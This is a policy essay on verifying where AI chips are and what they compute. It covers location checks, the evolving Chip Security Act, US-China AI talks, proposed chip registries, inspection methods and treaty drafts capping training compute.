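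The keys also need protection, because anyone who obtained a chip's key could answer on its behalf from somewhere else. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, and their proof of concept identified previously seen chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. That figure does not measure how accurately the chips could be located. An owner may also try to distort the timing or attack the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register of chips and their locations, and more servers near the countries with the highest risk of diversion.

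### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation methods including satellite positioning, signal delay and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Each method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

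| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | High | Qualifies |
| Signal delay | High | Qualifies |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not secure enough |
| Shipping and sales documents | Low | Not one of its categories |

The two studies mainly disagree about returned chips, which is odd because an embassy official would have the chip in hand. Avellar and Grunewald mention swapped serial numbers and replicas, so the disagreement may be over how easily officials could spot them.

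CSET then compared the two methods that passed, inspections and signal delay, by estimating the cost of each and the number of diverted chips it should find in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections didn't find more chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. The result is one-sided, but the number of scenarios doesn't make it proportionally more certain, because one model with one set of assumptions generated them all. The two methods also do different jobs, since a missing or suspicious reply to a signal is only a lead, and someone still has to visit the site to find out what happened.

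CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", though an earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, called a software-only scheme relatively cheap. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on that study, put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure would buy roughly 400 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by the Super Micro case, so the servers are a minor expense for Nvidia. The staff who follow up the leads will probably cost more, and the Bureau, which would employ them, is already short of staff. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau in fiscal 2027, nearly twice what Congress provided for 2026.

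CSET concludes that location checks would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that the Bureau at first let companies choose their own method, provided it meets all four criteria, and decide later whether to prescribe one. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however often the chip changes hands, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A seller that monitors its own best customers, as Nvidia would have had to do with Megaspeed, has a reason not to investigate them closely.

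### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. Licence holders would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. According to the findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), such mechanisms could also allow more flexible export controls, with faster and larger shipments to more partners.

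The bill has become much looser since then. The 2025 House version required a chip to have mechanisms "that implement location verification", according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *H.R. 3447*. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version under which a chip must be "secured by" a mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether it has been illegally diverted. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), also mentions legal attestations and location trackers. The Commerce Department decides which to require. It could choose signal delay, or it could accept signed statements, the weakest of the methods compared above, if it deemed them reliable.

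The deadlines have also slipped. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal experience, quotes the committee's text at length and compares it with the original.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | If enacted in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | After 180 days | Within one year | December 2027 |
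| Rule on reports to the Bureau | After 180 days | Within one year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | After one year | Within two years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman blames industry pressure for the delays, which is plausible but a guess. She also objects that "periodic" audits give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The text doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this in its rule.

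The reporting duty, however, has grown stronger. Companies would have to inform the Bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. A chip's prolonged failure to respond would be enough to require a report, whereas the 2025 text required one only if the company had evidence of diversion. This suits a method in which a missing response is the most common warning sign, although the Bureau will get many reports about broken hardware unless its rule lets companies explain ordinary failures in bulk.

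Another clause would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip covered by the Act. Such a record would come close to the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed, and Rehman is right that it would be useful well beyond smuggling cases. The new duty would apply to chips already installed abroad only if someone re-exported or transferred them.

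CBO expects the Act to create enough extra work at the Bureau for ten employees, who would cost an average of $240,000 each a year. The total is $12 million between 2026 and 2031, which covers writing the rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. That is very little for a system meant to cover hundreds of thousands of chips a year, and it makes sense only if companies do most of the checking.

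According to Eastland, the version negotiated for the defence bill requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The dates in the table may still change until the final text is public.

### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia representatives apparently said otherwise in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that they had said to him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

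Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

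Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably no more than 1 or 2 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the new requirement should increase coverage. The requirement applies only to certain cloud companies, so other buyers could still go without Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia can also change the policy at any time, which is one argument for a law.

After this announcement, it's difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible. A better objection is that a tool that helps cooperative customers keep track of their equipment may not have been tested against owners who want to deceive it, as smugglers do. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports the case for using the checks anyway, to direct a small agency towards the most suspicious buyers. For this purpose, the checks only need to make cheating harder and more expensive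 than it is today.

### Backdoors and off switches

China's government has objected to tracking mostly by questioning the chips' security. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 about two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes Beijing's suspicion that American chips might give the United States access, which Nvidia rejects. Software experts told Reuters that verifying a chip's location need not weaken its security.

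The experts seem to be right that a signal-delay check need not reveal the user's data or program, since the chip's reply has to contain only a signed random number. But a buyer must trust that the firmware does nothing more, and the manufacturer controls the updates. This is true of any modern chip, with or without tracking. A legal duty imposed by a rival government gives the buyer another reason to worry.

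The more serious fear is that someone could switch the chips off remotely. Nvidia says there should be "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says in response that the bill forbids all three, but the clause it quotes is weaker. Under that clause, the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.) The clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from building an off switch or a later law from requiring one.

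Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter bill in the new year. It would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the remote enforcement that Sastry and colleagues considered highly speculative, and buyers who suspected that location checks were a first step toward such control would feel they had been right.

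These suspicions could cost American companies some sales. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim was to preserve American supremacy in AI. Once good alternatives are available, a government that dislikes being tracked may turn to chips that don't report to an American server. Most buyers have little choice for now because Huawei can't meet demand even in China, but the risk will grow as Chinese output increases.

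### Where a chip is and what it computes

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. This goes too far as a criticism of anti-smuggling checks, because a chip licensed for Singapore that turns up in Shenzhen is a clear violation whatever it is doing. But location checks would not catch Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The million or so H100-equivalents they are thought to rent would pass, since the chips are where their owners say they are.

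Location data falls even further short of what regulators need to address systemic risk. A regulator worried about a dangerous training run needs to know how much computation it used, what kind of model it produced and whether anyone tested that model. Location data can help a little at the start. If it showed 50,000 H100s at one site, officials would know that someone there had the hardware for a very large training run, and where to ask, but not whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. The Act also covers only exported chips, so officials would get no data from it on the clusters in the United States where most of the largest training runs take place.

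Engineers have proposed two ways of checking what chips are computing. One relies on equipment outside the chip, which avoids having to trust the chip's own security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a network tap, a device vetted by both the inspecting and the inspected side, which would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the work the owner has declared. The other uses sensors such as power meters. The owner declares its jobs, a separate set of secured chips repeats some of the work to see whether the results match, and the meters show whether the declared jobs account for all the power used. If a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts a chip, and the declared work explains only 15 megawatts, then about 8,000 chips are doing undeclared work.

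Both kinds of device could be added to existing data centres, a large advantage over methods that need a new generation of chips. In practice the calculations would be less exact, because power use varies with the task and idle machines also draw power. Repeating part of a training run also means giving the secured chips access to the developer's model and data, so both the developer and the inspectors have to be satisfied that the chips are secure.

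The other way is to build the check into the hardware. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which adds a secure processor that could enforce agreed rules on what the AI chip does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a strong version would make location checks largely unnecessary, since a regulator could rely on the chip to follow the rules anywhere. If such a processor existed, adding location checks to it would probably take less than a year. Building the processor would be harder. The H100 appears to have some protection against owners reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware, but according to the paper that protection is probably inadequate and new chips could be needed.

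In June 2025 the same study rated signal-delay tracking as highly feasible, with a timescale of two to four years. By late 2026 Nvidia was requiring a form of it from some customers. Checks on what a chip computes have advanced much more slowly and are still mostly designs and small experiments. The Chip Security Act calls for Commerce to study stronger safeguards, including some against misuse, according to the sponsors' summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If Commerce took all the time the March text allows and then required new hardware, that hardware would not be widespread until about the end of 2034, since Ansari expects new chips to take four years to spread.

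## Talks, institutions and proposed agreements between states

No agreement between states limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model or requires governments to declare their AI chips. American rules apply in other countries, with or without their consent, because the chips depend on American technology. Governments have met often since 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and researchers have drafted treaties and worked out how inspectors might enforce them.

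### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the closest any summit has come to restraining training, but each company sets its own level and nobody can enforce the promise.

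The later summits moved away from safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Computing power came up there as something poorer countries lack. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

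The network of AI safety institutes does more technical work. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Its members jointly test models and compare methods, for instance to see whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. They work on existing models and have no power to demand access to models or data centres.

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for it in February 2025. Companies answer a public questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models and govern themselves. They can leave out how many chips they own and how much compute they used, and nobody audits the answers.

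In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

| Forum | The United States and China | Chips and compute | Does it bind states? |
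| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summits | Both attend | Wider access to computing | No |
| Network of institutes | United States only | Not covered | No |
| G7 code and OECD reports | China is in neither body | No count of chips or training compute | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | China supports them; the United States opposed the panel's appointment | Wider access to computing | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The United States signed in 2024; China did not | Not covered | Yes, once they ratify it and it takes effect |

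The convention is the exception in the last column, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the size of the models a government can train.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which own most of the world's AI chips, held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. Those talks led to a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the American delegation wanted to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated that as an academic worry and turned to export controls, according to four participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The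 two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. At their summit in Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because they could give Washington intelligence on how far China has got and where it feels vulnerable.

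The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired it. The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions chips, compute or verification.

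The channel is meant to help a country find out quickly whether an incident was an attack or an accident, for example if an AI agent from the other country broke into a hospital or a power company. But the announcements did not define an incident or say who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report such incidents, so the US government might learn of an accident from the press, as the European Commission did with some of this year's cases.

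The fullest published Chinese agenda for the next session is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The version published by Wallstreetcn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes that the United States and China first define what counts as a major risk, then agree on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also proposes giving more countries a voice. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither agenda includes chips or training compute.

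Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, which would be hard because an order that a human approved looks the same from outside as one that a machine issued.

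The next formal session was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government appears to have published a result by early December. The dialogue has therefore produced an incident channel on paper and an oral understanding about military decisions.

The United States and China continued to dispute chips outside the dialogue. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States would keep its chip limits and had curtailed remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's commerce ministry had already complained that the rule on rented chips violated the presidents' understandings. On 1 December it added that the rule was meant to suppress Chinese AI and interfered with China's normal cooperation with other countries, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險*. China has so far retaliated only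 verbally. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports. The presidents were due to meet again in Florida in December.

The officials in the AI dialogue also bargain over tariffs, magnets and chip sales in the parallel trade talks, so a Chinese negotiator has good reason to see any proposal to count chips as an attempt to improve the American position on exports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

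### How an international chip registry would work

Any limit on training would have to start with knowing where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry in 2024, and most later treaty designs assume something like it. In its simplest form it works like the accounts of a warehouse:

expected stock = last count + chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped

Seller and buyer would both report each transfer, so a false entry by one would show up as a mismatch. Inspectors would compare the expected stock at a site with the chips in the racks and watch old chips being destroyed. They could also check chip factories' production figures against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. Each H100 uses five working stacks of this memory, so five million stacks should correspond to about a million H100s.

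The accounts would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so an error of 1 percent would be 200,000 of them. That many in one cluster, running at 40 percent of peak, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days. Honest mistakes alone could produce an error that large, because chips break, companies merge and clerks mistype serial numbers. Inspectors would have to look at where the discrepancies were, since 20,000 chips missing from a single owner would be much more worrying than 200,000 missing in ones and twos across the world.

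A complete list would also show a rival where a state keeps its military computers. To address the same problem in nuclear arms control, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed in 2019, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, that a state hand over its full declaration in a sealed digital form and open it one entry at a time. The state could not change an entry later without being caught. If satellite images pointed to a building the state had not yet disclosed, inspectors could ask for proof that it was on the list from the start. Two rivals could use this method for data centres, beginning with a few sites and continuing as each found the other honest. It would not reveal a site that a state had left off the list and kept hidden.

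The closest things to a chip registry today are national. The US rule of November 2026 requires monthly reports on some shipments to five countries, and the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record where exported chips are. China has no reason to trust either set of records, and neither covers chips made in China or used in the United States.

### Checking what the chips are doing

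*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or a secret data centre, grouped by how much cooperation they require from the inspected state.

| What the inspected state must accept | Methods | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or nothing | Satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | A clue seldom proves what a building is used for |
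| Visitors | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The host can refuse or delay |
| Rules on hardware | Chip location tracking, reports generated by the chip | Older chips lack the functions, and owners may tamper with them |

The paper concentrates on unauthorised development. It leaves to later research how to detect forbidden uses of a finished model, such as research that speeds up AI development, though it suggests that chips might one day recognise unauthorised code. The omission is serious for a treaty, because a state could keep within a training limit and still run a dangerous model on a very large scale.

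Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one of the most detailed inspection schemes. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from. They could repeat a small part of that run to check whether it gives the same result. Because the fingerprints stay on the chip, inspectors could discover a violation after it was over.

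The number of chips inspectors must sample depends heavily on the size of the training run they are looking for. A developer secretly training with 10^26 operations over two months would need about 50,000 H100s, or one in every 400 of the world's H100-equivalents. If every chip were on the list and held reliable fingerprints, a random sample of about 920 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period would need only 500 H100s, and the sample would have to grow to about 92,000 for the same chance. Enforcing a lower limit on training compute therefore requires inspecting many more chips.

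*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to detect violations. One uses security features in the chip, two use monitoring devices attached to it (the network taps and power sensors mentioned earlier), and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it once in 64 cases. The chance of missing it would be higher if the methods shared a weakness. For example, a state that controlled the building, the staff and the electricity supply might defeat several at once.

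The paper concludes that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but only after significant progress on the research problems it lists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also finds that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access, such as inspectors in the data centre, can often replace them.

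Governments could therefore begin sooner than the hardware timetables suggest, but they would face more political resistance. Once the hardware is mature, a chip could be used to prove compliance with a rule without revealing anything else. Until then, inspectors would have to walk through the building, question engineers and read logs, the kind of access that companies and armed forces most dislike. Funding looks like a smaller difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs its nuclear inspections on less than €200 million a year, roughly the price of 7,000 AI chips at the Super Micro rate.

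### Treaties that would cap training

The most complete draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute is a Californian non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. Its draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into registered facilities, where inspectors could monitor them.

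These limits are far below the computing power developers now use to train leading models. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the permitted maximum, and even DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as much. The draft would leave existing AI services available but stop companies from training successors on a similar scale.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a laboratory with one such cluster (worth roughly $500,000) could hardly exceed the cap alone. It could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in 18 days, however, so the monitoring of smaller runs would have gaps.

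A fixed cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the draft restricts research too, including work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is probably its most difficult demand. Algorithms are harder to inspect than chips because they can be written down in a notebook, and enforcing the restrictions would require more supervision of scientists than most democracies have accepted in peacetime. According to the proposal, the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but new methods could undermine it and the political will does not exist.

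They also list steps that governments could take before any treaty. States would locate chips and data centres, begin tracking the chips, fund research on hardware that can verify location and workload, set up AI hotlines, share the locations of large data centres, and avoid building covert ones. The US–China incident channel is a first step towards a hotline, and Congress is close to requiring some tracking. No two rival states have exchanged lists of data centres.

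Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify states and leave them to regulate their own companies. A country that failed to meet the standard could lose access to AI chips, and members would refuse imports of products made with uncertified AI. In civil aviation, inspectors similarly audit a country's regulator, and other governments can then restrict flights from that country. The scheme would be much less intrusive than the Institute's draft. The chip penalty works only on countries that need foreign chips, so it is effective against most of the world but weak against the United States and, increasingly, China.

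### Hidden chips and scattered training

Undeclared chips are the most obvious obstacle to a registry. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which gives an idea of how many a registry might initially miss. According to the same Straits Times report on Xi's response, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027.

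If the aim is to prevent anyone from overtaking the leading developers, a hidden stock of chips loses importance as better chips enter the registry. It still matters under a fixed cap on operations, because an old H100 can perform as many operations in 2030 as it did in 2023. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about a month while drawing 1.25 megawatts, which could easily pass for the power use of a factory or a large office complex. A cluster that could reach 10^26 in two months would draw more than 60 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal. The first agreement that works, if there is one, will probably target projects of that size.

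Training spread over many places is a related problem. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape registration, could together perform 10^24 operations in 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, or in 73 days at a quarter of that efficiency. Defenders of a cap answer that somebody would still have to buy 1,600 chips, install them at a hundred addresses and write the software, and that each step leaves records or involves people who might talk. That answer is fairly good for a company in an open society, but a government that ordered its own agencies to do the work would face fewer leaks.

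### Secrets, sovereignty and distrust

A data centre may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and military work in the same building. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent for inspecting such a site without exposing its secrets. It allows "managed access", under which a host may cover equipment or switch off screens that are irrelevant to the inspection, provided it answers the inspectors' question another way. More than 190 states have accepted these terms, but none has ever used the right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator, which suggests that governments are reluctant to use such powers even after agreeing to them.

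The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles because they trusted each other very little. Distrust is a stronger argument against verification when it concerns the equipment used for it. Washington can treat an American-made chip's reports on its own activity as evidence, but Beijing suspects such chips of containing backdoors, and the United States is very unlikely to accept Huawei's assurances about its own chips. Devices that both sides have examined would help, as would simple methods that both can check for themselves, such as counting serial numbers.

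Scientists in the two countries agree more than their governments do. In Venice in September 2024, a group that included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio called for independent research into verifying AI safety claims. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US–China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This might be an easier subject than chips, because each government could impose such duties at home without letting in the other's inspectors.

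Neither the US nor the Chinese government is asking for a limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though Fox News reported him saying the same week that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national regulations. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with either remark.

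### What China and other states ask for

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and calls for the UN to lead. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an evident reference to the American chip rules, which American officials see as a safety measure. A safety framework published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024 lists foreign export restrictions among the risks of AI, because they could cut off chips, software and tools.

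In July 2025 China released an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The plan calls for more computing infrastructure, especially in developing countries, and for common standards for measuring computing power. The standards are meant to help countries build and share more capacity, though they would also be useful to a treaty that limited training. China has supported human control and incident reporting but has not offered to declare its chips.

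States outside both blocs mostly ask for more compute. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 describes the lack of data centres and computing power as an obstacle to development, and African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. India made access to compute a central theme of its 2026 summit. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, Brazil, India, South Africa and other members, including China and Russia, wanted AI governance to centre on the UN.

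These governments would have reason to dislike the Institute's draft. One of its preparatory steps is to keep advanced chip development in a small group of countries, which would make the chips easier to track but leave all other countries dependent on that group. A university in Nairobi that bought 20 H100s would come under the same monitoring as a technology giant. The draft's supporters can reply that a cap would bind almost nobody outside the United States and China, and that poorer states would suffer from a disaster they had no part in causing. Neither argument addresses those states' lack of computing power, but a treaty could guarantee them time in monitored data centres, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises help with civilian nuclear power. They might ask for firmer guarantees than that treaty gave, since the nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament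 and still have their weapons.

Their consent also matters for practical reasons. Researchers at Oxford found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries in 2025, which makes inspection more manageable, but American and Chinese companies have built or want to build in several other countries, including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil. If the United States and China agreed to open only their own sites, either could rent a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and train models there, and inspectors would have no right to enter.
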